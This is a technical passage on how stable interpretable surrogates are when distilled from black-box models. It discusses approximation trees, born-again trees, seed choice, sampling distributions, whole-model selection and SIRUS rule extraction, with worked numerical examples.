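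Because P never changes, the estimated tree converges to a single target, the exact greedy tree under P. Approximation trees have no such target because they smooth only the rows that reach a node. If a patient is aged 49 and their noisy copy would be 51, that copy is missing from the node for patients over 50, so inputs just above 50 are rarer there than in the smoothed data at the root. The effect is small if the noise is small compared with the width of the node.

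An analyst can't tell from convergence how large n must be. In the basic procedure she sets n in advance, but choosing between nearly tied splits at one node may require a thousand times as many points as choosing a clear leader at another. She could combine the two ideas by sampling from a fixed P and applying the split test at each node.

The mixture can also vary, because Bastani and colleagues fit it by expectation maximisation, an iterative method whose result can depend on where it starts. Two analysts who fit their own mixtures may therefore have different exact greedy trees, and sampling more points would bring each analyst's tree closer to her own exact one. The mixture also depends on the number of clusters. With only one, age and cholesterol would be independent among the synthetic patients even if they were closely correlated among the real ones. To make their results comparable,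 the analysts should use the same fitted mixture.

### Two kinds of born-again tree

The name "born-again tree" refers to two unrelated methods, only one of which involves sampling. Leo Breiman and Nong Shang introduced the name in a 1996 technical report, *Born Again Trees*, for a single tree that replaces a combination of many trees. They fitted the single tree to synthetic data labelled by the combination. This is distillation in the usual sense, so a new synthetic sample can change the tree.

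*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal and Schiffer, 2020) reuses the name for a method that needs no synthetic data. It searches for the smallest single tree that gives the same prediction as a tree ensemble for every possible input. This is possible because an ensemble contains a finite number of thresholds. If it uses three thresholds on age and four on cholesterol, they divide the input space into 4 × 5 = 20 rectangles, and the ensemble's prediction is constant within each. An algorithm can work through the 20 rectangles instead of sampling patients.

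Pseudo-sampling variance is then zero, but several trees may tie for the smallest size, and the algorithm's tie-breaking rule determines which one an analyst sees. The method can also require heavy computation, because ten features with ten thresholds each give 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, boxes. Even the smallest exact tree may be too large to read.

The method does not extend to ordinary neural networks with continuous inputs. A network might predict disease whenever a weighted sum of age and cholesterol exceeds some value, which gives a sloping boundary. Each test in a decision tree cuts parallel to an axis, so a finite tree can only approximate the slope with steps. The analyst again needs an input distribution to decide where the approximation matters most.

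### Why a fixed seed does not help

An analyst can reproduce a tree with much less computation by fixing the seed, the starting value that determines a computer's random numbers. Every run then draws the same pseudo-sample and, on the same software, grows the same tree.

Fixing the random seed makes the run repeatable but leaves the tree as unstable as before. With the fixed-sample baseline, 100 pseudo-samples of the questionnaire forest gave 100 different trees. If Zhou and colleagues had fixed the seed, all 100 runs would have given the same tree, but only because they shared a seed. Another seed would have given a different tree. A small change in the code, such as drawing the features in a different order, can also change the sample even with the same seed.

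A fixed seed is still useful for finding errors and for letting others check a published result, but it can hide the fact that an analyst picked the seed for the tree it produced. If race appears in the trees from 86% of seeds, an analyst who tries ten seeds has a 78% chance of finding at least one tree without race. She could then publish that tree with its seed as a fully repeatable result. Auditors should therefore ask for the results from many seeds, chosen before anyone has looked at the trees.

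A procedure can also be deterministic in use because all its randomness occurred earlier, in training. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, trained a second network, the I-Net, that takes a neural network's weights as input and outputs a decision tree. Over ten trials on each of eight data sets, the fidelity of the I-Net's trees had a standard deviation of zero, compared with up to 34 percentage points for trees fitted to random samples. The standard deviation was probably zero because all the trials used the same trained I-Net, which always gives the same tree for the same weights. An I-Net trained from another seed might give a different tree, so measuring the method's stability would require retraining the I-Net.

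### The input distribution decides which tree becomes stable

A different input distribution can put a different feature at the root of the target tree. In the earlier heart disease example, the network predicts disease if the electrocardiogram (ECG) is abnormal and at least one of two correlated risk factors, age and cholesterol, is present. For the realistic patients in that example, age and cholesterol score exactly the same as root splits, and the ECG scores far lower.

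Now suppose the analyst samples all eight combinations of the three features equally often:

| Split at the root | Gini gain, realistic patients | Gini gain, equal combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Age | about 0.20 | 0.031 |
| Cholesterol | about 0.20 | 0.031 |
| ECG | 0.115 | 0.281 |

The ECG now leads by 0.25, so a few dozen points are enough to make the root reproducible. The network has not changed, and the tie between age and cholesterol has only moved down a level, to the patients with an abnormal ECG.

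The new tree is also a worse summary of the realistic patients. With two levels, it tests the ECG and then, for example, age. Under equal sampling, half of the younger patients with an abnormal ECG are labelled as diseased, so the leaf for those patients could predict either class. On the realistic patients, the tree agrees with the network in 92% of cases if that leaf predicts "healthy" and in 68% if it predicts disease. The unstable trees that start with age or cholesterol agree in 98%. Choosing the sampling distribution by how quickly the root stabilises would therefore produce a less faithful tree for these patients.

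Marton and colleagues tested how the distribution of synthetic inputs affects trees distilled from neural networks. They assumed that the training data were unavailable, as can happen with confidential medical or bank records, so an analyst has to guess where the real inputs lie. They fitted ordinary decision trees to 10,000 synthetic points from each of three sources: a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, a standard normal distribution, and a random mixture of several distribution types. They measured fidelity on real test cases. The table gives averages over ten trials for four of the eight data sets.

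| Data set | Mixture of types | Uniform | Standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (original Wisconsin data) | 84% | 39% | 32% |
| Heart disease | 75% | 86% | 80% |
| House loans | 77% | 97% | 60% |
| Credit card default | 69% | 75% | 34% |

No source of synthetic points was best in every case, and drawing more than 10,000 points did not raise fidelity. On the breast cancer data, trees grown on samples from the standard normal distribution had a fidelity of only 31.88% in all ten trials, even though each trial used a new sample. This is probably because every tree put all the real patients in one class. The trials measured fidelity but not structure, so they don't show whether the ten trees used the same tests.

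The normal distribution did so badly because it rarely produces points in the region where the real patients are, as a rough calculation shows. Marton and colleagues assume that features are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A standard normal value falls in that range 34% of the time, so nine independent values all do so about once in 16,000 draws. A sample of 10,000 points would therefore usually contain at most one point from that region.

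In their credit card example, the network predicts from 23 features whether a client will default. The distilled tree first splits on whether a past payment exceeded 373,000 and, if so, always predicts no default. Only 6 of the 30,000 real clients had made such a payment, and 29,928 of the 30,000 ended up in a single leaf that predicts default. The tree agreed with the network on 82.7% of the synthetic clients but on only 25.3% of the real ones. A larger synthetic sample from the same source might well have made the first split perfectly reproducible, even though so few real clients meet its condition.

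Lu and Lee's uniform sampling has a milder form of this problem. In the tree they distilled from the support vector machine, two branches contained none of the 506 real observations. Lu and Lee removed these branches, and they recommend showing the percentage of real observations at every node. This check is easy to run on any surrogate and would have immediately revealed the problem in the credit card tree. But it requires real data, which the analyst in Marton and colleagues' scenario does not have.

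An analyst who perturbs real rows still has to choose how much noise to add. Zhou and colleagues describe a noise variance of about 1/50 of each feature's range. Taken literally, this makes the amount of noise depend on the feature's units. For ages from 20 to 80, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.1 years if age is in years, but about four months if it is in months. Stating the noise's standard deviation as a share of the feature's standard deviation avoids this dependence.

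The journal version of *Approximation trees* leaves the choice of sampling distribution to the analyst, who may want to cover all possible inputs or concentrate on cases that resemble one patient. Two auditors who want comparable trees therefore need to agree on the distribution, including the noise level, before they compare splits. They can repeat the distillation under a second plausible distribution to see which splits depend on that choice.

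## Choosing among whole trees and rule lists

Testing one split at a time works only for surrogates that grow by splitting. A falling rule list comes from a random search through lists, and a symbolic formula comes from simulated evolution, so neither has intermediate steps to test. In *A Generic Approach for Statistical Stability in Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) compare finished models instead. All their experiments use random forests as teachers, though the method would also work for a neural network.

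### From candidates to a winner

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect candidate surrogates within a limit on complexity, such as a maximum depth of three.
2. Group them by structure, ignoring the thresholds in trees.
3. Draw a fresh pseudo-sample of n points and calculate each candidate's average loss on it. Keep the best candidate in each group.
4. Take the best of these as the leader. For each rival, use the gap in average loss to estimate the chance that another sample of n points would put it ahead, and add up the chances.
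5. Stop if the total is below the tolerance α. Otherwise, raise n until the predicted total falls below α, and start again with new candidates.

If n reaches a cap, the procedure returns whichever model is ahead.

The loss is cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability that the surrogate gives to the teacher's label. If the forest labels a lesion malignant, the loss is 0.11 for a tree that gives malignancy a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 for a tree that gives it 0.1. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues describe the same comparison as a comparison of estimated fidelity.

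Suppose the leader has an average loss of 0.300 on 1,000 points, two rivals have average losses of 0.305 and 0.330, and the difference in loss between the leader and each rival has a standard deviation of 0.2 across points. In a second sample of 1,000, the closer rival has a 29% chance of beating the leader, and the other has almost no chance. The analyst needs about 8,700 points in each sample to bring the chance that either rival beats the leader below 5%.

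Two problems can arise when coding the method. The preprint's formula for cross-entropy lacks its minus sign, so minimising it as printed would select the worst model. Also, if all the training points in a leaf share one label, the tree gives the other label a probability of zero there, and a single fresh point with that other label in that leaf makes the tree's loss infinite. Keeping every leaf's probability slightly away from 0 and 1 avoids this.

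### Where the candidates come from

For trees, Zhou and colleagues draw 100 pseudo-samples and fit an ordinary greedy tree to each.

For rule lists, they use a Bayesian sampler, which moves among possible lists and visits better-fitting ones more often. They argue that, with enough data, one long run would give the same variety of lists as fitting to many pseudo-samples. They cite the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, but it concerns quantities that vary smoothly, such as the risk attached to a rule, so it does not clearly cover the choice of rules. In practice the sampler often gets stuck, and they pool 1,000 lists from each of ten runs, with each run using its own pseudo-sample.

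They use genetic programming for formulas. A computer generates random formulas, alters and recombines them, keeps those that predict best and repeats the process. The 10,000 formulas in the last generation are the candidates. A formula can take several equivalent forms, such as x + 1 and x + 2 − 1, so software simplifies each one before the grouping. The grouping also ignores numerical coefficients. The formulas may use only addition and multiplication, because searching with more operators would have taken too much computation.

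### How a rule list can change by reordering alone

Two rule lists can contain the same rules in a different order and fit the teacher almost equally well. Consider two rules from the mammography example, one for an ill-defined margin in a patient of at least 60 and one for an irregular shape. Suppose they apply to 400 of 1,000 synthetic patients:

| Which rules apply | Patients | Labelled malignant by the teacher |
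|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 95 |
| Margin and age only | 100 | 85 |
| Shape only | 200 | 164 |

If the margin rule comes first, it covers 200 patients with a risk of 90%, and the shape rule covers the remaining 200 with a risk of 82%. If the shape rule comes first, it covers 300 patients at 86.3%, which leaves 100 for the margin rule at 85%. The risk falls from the first rule to the second in both lists, so both are valid falling rule lists. No patient's estimated risk differs by more than five percentage points between the two lists.

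The margin-first list fits slightly better, by 0.0026 in average loss. The shape-first list would look better in about 15% of samples of 1,000 points, and by the sample-size formula it takes about 5,100 points to choose between them reliably. Sometimes the falling constraint, under which risk cannot rise from one rule to the next, excludes one of the lists. For example, if the teacher labelled 88 patients in the middle row malignant, the shape-first list would need a risk of 86.3% followed by one of 88%.

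### Results on two data sets

Zhou and colleagues trained one random forest on each data set, kept it fixed and ran the procedure 100 times with new random seeds. They set α at 5%, started with 1,000 points and capped n at 100,000. Trees and formulas had a maximum depth of three, and rule lists had at most three rules. The table gives the share of runs that produced the most common structure, both when stopping at 1,000 points and with the full procedure.

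| Surrogate | Mammography, 1,000 points | Mammography, full procedure | Breast cancer, 1,000 points | Breast cancer, full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 44% | 100% | 11% | 94% |
| Rule list | 21% | 94% | 33% | 100% |
| Formula | 66% | 83% | 48% | 95% |

At 1,000 points, the most frequent mammography rule list appeared in 21% of runs, and a version with its first two rules swapped appeared in 19%. In the larger comparison, the swapped version rose to 94% and the earlier leader fell to 1%. An analyst who fitted 100 lists to small samples and kept the most frequent one would therefore have chosen a list that almost never appears in the larger comparison.

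The leading formulas contain no products. On the mammography data, the top formula is a weighted sum of irregular shape, circumscribed margin and age of at least 60, plus a constant. The second, at 10%, uses oval shape instead of age and has no constant. Since the grouping ignores coefficients, two runs can count as identical even if one gives age a much larger weight than the other.

The table compares results from 1,000 points with results from up to 100,000, so it does not show how much of the gain in stability comes from comparing whole models. The natural baseline would have been an ordinary greedy tree fitted to 100,000 points, which might also have been far more stable.

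For trees, there is reason to think that the larger samples account for much of the stability. The two mammography trees with shares of 44% and 18% at 1,000 points sort patients into the same eight groups, but the first tests shape before margin and the second does the reverse. With the best possible risk in each leaf, the two trees make identical predictions, so comparing their losses gives no real reason to prefer either. Yet the first tree was selected in all 100 full runs. The most likely explanation is that the second tree stopped appearing among the candidates, because the greedy algorithm almost always puts shape at the root when it has enough points.

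The number of candidate trees needed fits this explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that ten candidates gave very promising results. At 1,000 points, the most common breast cancer tree appears in only 11% of fits, so ten candidates would miss it in 31% of runs. Ten can be enough only if the most common structure becomes much more common as the samples grow.

### The comparison with approximation trees

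Zhou and colleagues also ran approximation trees, which test each split separately, with the same α, starting size, cap and depth. The most common structure appeared in 80% of runs on the mammography data, compared with 100% for their own method, and in 14% of runs on the breast cancer data, compared with 94%.

They speculate that split-by-split methods control less well for multiple testing because each decision depends on the ones before it. Their results for S-LIME, which explains a single prediction by selecting features one at a time, offer mixed support for this. Its most common list of five features appeared in 55% of mammography runs but in 93% of breast cancer runs. Because S-LIME also chooses sequentially, sequential choice alone cannot explain the 14%.

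The identical settings also made the comparison uneven. The whole-tree method applies the 5% tolerance to the whole model, while the approximation tree applies it to each of its seven splits. At 5% per split, the whole approximation tree would reappear in only about 70% of refits. Each split would need a tolerance of about 0.7% to make the test even. The label limits differed too. The approximation tree could use at most 700,000 labels, 100,000 for each split, while the whole-tree method would use about ten million in its last round if each of the 100 candidates had its own sample of 100,000.

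The looser tolerance does not explain a figure as low as 14%. In the 2018 experiments, approximation trees for a breast cancer forest reached 69% with five levels of splits, and a match required the same features and thresholds. Those trees could use 500,000 points per split, and their synthetic data had a different amount of noise, so the low figure may be due more to the settings than to the method.

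The two methods may also have been converging on different trees. As Zhou and colleagues explained in 2018, the approximation-tree method generates the points for a node by adding noise to the real rows that reach it, whereas the whole-tree method draws every point from the full distribution. When the noise is heavy, the inputs within a node differ between the methods. On the mammography data, all four of the lowest nodes in the approximation trees split on whether the patient is at least 60, while those in the whole-tree method's winning tree use four different splits.

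Counting exact structures also understates the stability of the approximation trees. The 80% tree and the 20% tree appear to differ only in the order of their first two tests, so they sort patients into the same groups. On the breast cancer data, the four most common trees, which cover 43% of runs, share their top three splits and differ only on the lowest level.

### How complexity raises the sample size

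Deeper trees are harder to stabilise because there are more possible trees and their losses are closer together. With 30 features, there are about 22 billion ways to assign features to the seven splits of a full tree of depth three. For the 127 splits of a full tree of depth seven, the number has 188 digits.

Zhou and colleagues express the effect in a theorem. Let η be the true gap in loss between two candidates divided by the standard deviation of one point's difference, and let η* be the smallest such value, ignoring sign, between any two of the N candidates. The theorem gives the probability that the procedure stops at sample size n as at least

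1 − N √((8/π) ln(N/2α)) · exp(−nη*²/2).

As the complexity limit rises, N grows and η* shrinks, and both make the procedure less likely to stop.

The formula understates the chance of not stopping, because its proof drops a term as negligible and the resulting error grows with n. With two candidates, η* = 0.05, α = 5% and 10,000 points, the formula puts that chance at no more than 0.002%, but the exact probability under the same assumptions is 0.4%. The theorem also limits the size of the next sample, but for 1,000 points and 100 candidates the limit is 1.9 billion, too large to help in planning.

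A more useful estimate follows from the sample-size formula and a bound on normal values that the proof also uses. To separate a leader from N equally close rivals, the analyst needs at most about

n = 4 ln(N/2α)/η²

points. With η = 0.05 and 100 rivals this is 11,000. A hundred times as many rivals raises it only to 18,000, whereas halving η raises it to 44,000. So complexity does most of its harm by crowding the candidates together. Only gaps between the leader and its rivals matter here, since a tie between two poor candidates does not affect the choice.

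The experiments broadly agree with the theorem. With a maximum depth of seven on the breast cancer data, the procedure seemed to add no stability. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to candidates that perform so similarly that the test requires an infeasible number of points. The entropy of the structures across 100 runs generally fell as they raised the cap on points, but deeper trees needed a higher cap to reach the same stability.

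Having too few candidates could have the same effect at depth seven. If each of the 127 splits independently had a 95% chance of reappearing in a refit, the whole tree would reappear in 0.15% of refits. Another analyst's 100 candidates would then include the tree the first analyst selected only about 14% of the time, and comparing losses could not select it when it was missing.

### Sampling the features independently

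Zhou and colleagues repeated the tree experiment with simpler synthetic data, drawing each feature independently from a Gaussian distribution. (The dataset is given as mammography in the text but as breast cancer in the figure's caption, and the breast cancer data suit Gaussian sampling better.) The trees were more stable at depth three and about equally stable, or slightly less so, at greater depths.

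Sampling features independently separates candidates that would be nearly tied on real data. A split at the median radius of a cell nucleus and a split at the median perimeter send almost all real nuclei the same way. If the features are sampled independently, the two splits disagree on half of the synthetic nuclei, so the losses of the two trees can differ more. But this difference comes from nuclei with combinations such as a large radius and a small perimeter, which do not exist. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the differences may arise at combinations of features that are unlikely in practice.

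Their main experiments may have the same weakness. They add noise with a bandwidth of 2 to every continuous feature. If they first scaled the features to a standard deviation of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 2 would cut a correlation of 0.99 to about 0.2. On the original scales, the same noise would barely change a nucleus's area but would be far larger than the measure of concave points, which runs from 0 to about 0.3. Heavy noise in the main experiments would also explain why removing the correlations made only a modest difference.

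### Missing candidates and narrow wins

A structure that is absent from the candidates cannot be selected, however faithful it is. If a structure appears in 1% of fits, a set of 100 candidates includes it 63% of the time, and two analysts' separate sets both include it only 40% of the time. The tolerance α does not cover this risk, because it is based on the assumption that the second analyst compares the same candidates on a new sample. In practice, she generates her own candidates. Zhou and colleagues leave the uncertainty in the candidates to future theoretical work.

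This may be why the mammography formulas reached only 83%. Symbolic regression needed at least 10,000 candidates to work well, because a small population easily converges on a poor formula. If two genetic searches on the same data end with different formulas, the difference is fitting-seed variance, and more labels from the teacher will not remove it.

Greedy search also misses some good trees. In the earlier heart disease example, the smallest exact tree of depth three tests the electrocardiogram first, but greedy fits to realistic patients start with age or cholesterol. Both greedy trees reproduce the network exactly at depth three, so they tie at every sample size. The procedure accepts candidates from any source, so an analyst could add trees from an optimal search and decide in advance to prefer the tree with the fewest tests.

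With enough points, the procedure can also consistently select a model whose advantage is trivial. Suppose two models have losses of 0.3000 and 0.3005, and the difference between their losses on a single patient has a standard deviation of 0.05. About 54,000 points, well under the cap, are enough for the first model to win reliably, although its loss is less than 0.2% lower.

The breast cancer rule list that was selected in all 100 runs begins with a rule requiring the nucleus's area and radius each to fall in a particular range. At 1,000 points, 21% of runs gave the same list except that its first rule used only area. Area and radius nearly determine each other, so the extra condition can matter for few real nuclei, and an auditor should not take its perfect reproducibility as evidence that the forest uses radius separately from area. Listing every structure whose loss is within a preset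 margin of the selected one's would show such alternatives.

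## Extracting stable rules from many trees

A single tree has to put either age or cholesterol at its root, even when the two are almost tied. An analyst can instead grow thousands of trees on slightly different data, count how often each rule appears, and report the common ones. If age comes first in half of the trees and cholesterol in the other half, the summary includes both rules. Bénard, Biau and colleagues introduced a method of this kind for classification in *SIRUS* (Stable and Interpretable RUle Set, 2019) and extended it to numerical outputs in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020). Both papers fit SIRUS to real data, with no teacher model.

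### How SIRUS works

1. **Fix the cuts.** SIRUS computes the deciles of each numerical feature over the whole data set. Every split in every tree must use one of these values.
2. **Grow a forest of shallow trees.** Each tree gets a random resample of the data, and each node considers a random subset of the features, usually a third of them. The trees have two levels of splits.
3. **Count the paths.** A path is the set of tests leading to a node, including nodes halfway down. A full two-level tree has six paths, two with one test and four with two. The frequency of a path is the share of trees that contain it.
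4. **Apply a threshold.** SIRUS keeps the paths whose frequency exceeds a threshold p₀ and turns each into a rule.
5. **Remove redundant rules.** It drops any rule that is a linear combination of more frequent ones. "Over 50" and "50 or under" carry the same information, so only one stays. If the list contains "over 50" and "over 50 with an abnormal ECG", then "over 50 with a normal ECG" adds nothing either.
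6. **Combine the rest.** Each rule has two outputs, the average response among the cases that satisfy it and the average among all other cases. The classification version takes the plain average of the rules' outputs. The regression version weights them by ridge regression and allows no negative weights.

SIRUS produced seven rules from data on 887 Titanic passengers. The first predicts a 19% chance of survival for men and 74% for women. The second predicts 56% for passengers in first or second class and 24% for those in third. When Bénard and colleagues refitted the list on different portions of the data, five or six of the seven rules reappeared on average.

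### Why coarse cuts and counting help

Without the fixed cuts, a split at age 50.5 and one at 51 would count as two different rules. Exact cuts on a continuous feature almost never recur, so a second analyst could not reproduce any rule's frequency. Restricting the cuts usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Bénard and colleagues compared ordinary forests with forests whose cuts were limited to deciles on eight regression data sets. The share of unexplained variance rose by at most 0.05 on seven of the data sets, but from 0.13 to 0.24 on the eighth, which covered computer hardware.

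The threshold also favours short rules. With 100 features there are about a thousand possible rules with one test, millions with two and billions with three, so a three-test rule rarely appears in enough trees to pass. Even when Bénard and colleagues grew the trees to full depth, almost all the rules in the final lists had one or two tests.

The frequency of a split across many trees changes gradually as the data change, but the root of a single tree either stays the same or switches to another feature. For example, the heart disease network uses the ECG and two tied risk factors, age and cholesterol. Suppose that the patients also have six features that the network ignores, that every feature is a yes-or-no test, and that each node considers three of the nine features at random. Age is then the root whenever the draw includes age but not cholesterol, which happens in 25% of trees. The draw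 includes both in another 8%, and in those trees the root depends on the sample.

An analyst has the network label two pseudo-samples and fits a forest to each. In the first forest, age wins 80% of its direct contests with cholesterol, and in the second it wins 20%. These are the frequencies of the leading rules, after removing redundant ones and ignoring the order of the tests:

| Rule | Forest 1 | Forest 2 | Average over many refits |
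|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 31.7% | 26.7% | 29.2% |
| Cholesterol above 200 | 26.7% | 31.7% | 29.2% |
| Neither risk factor | 19.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| Abnormal ECG | 17.9% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Over 50 and abnormal ECG | 16.2% | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| Cholesterol above 200 and abnormal ECG | 13.7% | 16.2% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 10%, both forests give the same six rules, although a single greedy tree would have had a different root in each sample. At 15%, each forest gives five rules and the lists share only four, so the Dice-Sørensen index falls to 0.8. The other two rules are almost exactly at the threshold, so the sample determines which one is included.

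Even if the trees chose the same risk factor every time both were candidates for a split, the frequencies of the last two rules would stay between 12.8% and 17.1%. The exact tie between age and cholesterol therefore can't push either rule below the 10% threshold. Near-ties between splits do little harm in SIRUS, but the set of selected rules can become unstable when a rule's frequency is close to the threshold. An analyst can avoid this by sorting the frequencies and placing the threshold in a wide gap.

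### The stability theorem

Bénard and colleagues prove that SIRUS gives the same list every time if the sample is large enough. Let p\*(P) be the frequency that path P would have if every tree chose its splits using the true distribution of the data. As the sample size n grows, the probability that SIRUS selects exactly the paths with p\*(P) > p₀ tends to 1. The overlap between lists from two independent samples therefore also tends to 1. The theorem assumes that:

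- each tree uses aₙ points, drawn without replacement, where aₙ grows without limit but aₙ/n shrinks to zero;
- the number of trees grows without limit;
- the inputs have a positive density, and each feature's own density is continuous, bounded and positive;
- p₀ does not equal p\*(P) for any path.

The regression version also requires bounded outputs and a positive ridge penalty.

If p₀ equals some p\*(P), the rule for P can keep entering and leaving the list however large the sample becomes. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so an analyst cannot use it to work out how many data points she needs when a rule is merely close to the threshold.

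The condition on aₙ matters because trees that use most of the same data share its chance patterns. Suppose age and cholesterol are exactly tied as candidates for a split, and each tree draws n points with replacement, as forests usually do. The feature that leads in the full sample then leads in most of the trees. Among splits that choose between the two, the share that use age is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across refits, at any sample size, like the averaged indicator that Bühlmann and Yu analysed. If each tree draws only 1% of the points, the share stays near 50%, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. Bénard and colleagues use standard forest settings in their experiments, so the stability they measure does not come from small subsamples.

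### Measured overlap and accuracy

The classification experiments cover 19 public data sets, including medical, credit and spam data. Bénard and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which leaves out each tenth of the data in turn, and compared the lists from every pair of the ten fits. To make the comparison fair, they rounded the data to deciles for the rival methods as well. Averaging their results over the data sets gives:

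| Method | Rules | Rule overlap | Error (1 − AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | – | – | 0.09 |
| CART | 9 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Bayesian rule lists (18 data sets) | 6 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| RuleFit | 23 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Node harvest | 30 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| SIRUS | 16 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

SIRUS has the highest average overlap and is much more accurate than CART. Bayesian rule lists come close in average overlap, and on data about diseased trees their overlap was higher than that of SIRUS (0.94 against 0.73), but their average error is as high as CART's. The accuracy of SIRUS relative to a random forest varies by data set. It matched the forest on one heart disease data set, with an error of 0.10, but on the diseased tree data its error was 0.11 and the forest's was 0.007.

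On the eight regression data sets, the average overlap was 0.76 for SIRUS, 0.37 for node harvest and 0.29 for RuleFit. SIRUS used about eight rules, while the other two methods used more than 30. SIRUS left 45% of the variance unexplained on average, compared with 43% for node harvest, 39% for RuleFit and 35% for a random forest.

SIRUS's higher overlap comes partly from its shorter lists. When Bénard and colleagues lowered the threshold until SIRUS also produced about 50 rules, its accuracy improved but its overlap dropped to around 50%. In the regression experiments, they had also tuned the threshold for both stability and accuracy, but they did not tune the competing methods this way.

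The overlap figures are probably higher than independent samples would give. Any two training sets in ten-fold cross-validation share eight-ninths of their cases, whereas two pseudo-samples share none. The figures also come from ten fits with the same threshold, so they omit any variation from choosing it again for each fit.

### RuleFit, node harvest and inTrees

RuleFit and node harvest also start from a large collection of trees, so the difference in stability comes mainly from how they choose among the rules. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) introduced RuleFit, which fits a linear model to the rules with a lasso penalty that sets most of the weights to exactly zero. Rules from the same trees overlap heavily, and when two rules are nearly interchangeable, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other. This brings back the all-or-nothing choice between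 age and cholesterol. Bénard and colleagues consider this behavior the main reason for RuleFit's instability, and they instead use ridge regression, which spreads the weight over both rules.

*Node harvest* (2009) takes candidate rules from a random forest and finds non-negative weights for them that minimise the squared error. The weights of the rules that cover each training case must sum to one. Rules with zero weight drop out, so here too a small change in the data can remove a rule.

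RuleFit and node harvest can produce different rules when rerun on the same data. Bénard and colleagues ran both methods and SIRUS twice on measurements from 590 sensors in a semiconductor factory. RuleFit and node harvest each gave a quite different list the second time, while SIRUS gave the same six rules. In distillation, this variation would be fitting-seed variance. SIRUS reduces it by growing more trees, typically about ten times the usual 500, until a second run on the same data would share 95% of the rules on average. That stopping rule doesn't measure how much the rules would change with a second pseudo-sample.

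*Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (2014) extracts the rules from a trained ensemble, removes unnecessary tests and builds an ordered list. At each step it adds the rule with the lowest error on the cases not yet covered, breaking ties in favor of wider coverage and fewer tests. If the teacher is a forest, the analyst doesn't need to fit a second one, which removes one source of randomness. If the teacher is a network, the analyst would first have to fit a forest to its labels. The selection is greedy in either case, so when two rules nearly tie for first place, the choice between them can change every later rule.

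*SR4-Fit* (2026), by contrast, reports that RuleFit and the new SR4-Fit method had the highest rule overlap in 30 trials on each of six classification data sets. Overlap depends on how a study rounds thresholds, how much the data change between trials and how strong the penalty is, so this result may not contradict the findings that RuleFit is unstable. But the difference makes it unwise to rely on a published ranking without repeating the measurement on the model in question.

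Other recent methods build stability into rule selection. *MOSS* (2025) optimises stability alongside other objectives, measuring it as the average overlap between rule sets from many perturbed data sets. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) scores each rule by how many splits it shares with the other rules in the forest, then selects rules by integer programming. Unlike SIRUS, this score counts partial matches, but it measures recurrence within one forest, not across refits. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) jointly limits the number of rules and their depth to try to improve accuracy.

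### Applying the method to a network

No published experiment appears to have extracted rules this way from a neural network and measured their overlap across refits, so the procedure below is an inference. In the closest work, *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues fitted SIRUS, RuleFit and node harvest to a random forest's predictions. In eight simulated regression problems, node harvest matched the forest's predictions most consistently, and SIRUS did best where two subgroups followed different rules. The study compares predictions, the features used, complexity and running time, but not the overlap of rules between refits. Research on networks has tended to focus on teacher variance and semantic stability instead. For example, the review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) defines consistency as the agreement of the rules'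 predictions when the network is retrained.

SIRUS needs only inputs and outputs, so a network can take the place of the real labels:

1. The analyst chooses an input distribution and computes the deciles once, from the real data. She uses the same cuts in every refit.
2. She draws a fresh pseudo-sample of, say, 1,000 inputs for each tree, has the network label them, and grows a two-level tree.
3. She counts the paths, sets the threshold in a wide gap between frequencies, and removes the redundant rules.
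4. She repeats the whole procedure with the same threshold and reports the overlap between the lists. She also measures the fidelity of each list on new inputs.

Fixing the deciles ensures that lists counted as identical also have the same thresholds. SIRUS identifies a cut by its rank, such as "fifth decile", and the value at that rank can change from sample to sample. For example, if ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80, the median age of 1,000 sampled patients varies by about a year.

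Unlike SIRUS, which resamples one data set, this method draws a fresh pseudo-sample for each tree. The trees are therefore independent, and the variance from pseudo-sampling and from the fitting seed both shrink as the number of trees M grows. The standard error of a frequency p is then √(p(1 − p)/M). If a rule's true frequency is 15% and the threshold is 14%, about 3,500 trees reduce the chance of losing the rule to 5%. With 1,000 points per tree, that takes 3.5 million labels. If the gap is 0.1 percentage points, it takes about 345,000 trees. The trees do not need larger samples, because each frequency converges to a fixed value as M grows, even with only 1,000 points per tree.

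An analyst with fewer labels could draw one pseudo-sample of 100,000 points and give each tree 1,000 of them, which is closer to the theorem's setting. The theorem does not require noisy labels. Adding Gaussian noise to real rows satisfies its density condition for numerical features but not for categorical ones.

### What the reader gives up

A tree explains a prediction with one path, while a SIRUS list averages the outputs of all its rules. For a 60-year-old woman with a cholesterol of 180 and an abnormal ECG, the six rules in the heart disease example give risks of 80%, 16%, 80%, 60%, 100% and 13%, which average 58%. The network predicts disease for her with certainty. The reader can see what each rule contributes, but has to combine all six to explain the result.

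Fidelity depends heavily on which rules pass the threshold. With a cutoff of 50%, the six-rule list gives every patient the same label as the network, while the two-level trees agree with it on 98% of patients. The first forest's list at the 15% threshold lacks the rule about cholesterol and the ECG, and agrees with the network on only 84% of patients.

The lists can also contain near-duplicates, because SIRUS removes a rule only if it is an exact linear combination of other rules. A list of 11 rules for ozone levels in Los Angeles includes one rule for temperatures below 65°F and another for temperatures below 70°F.

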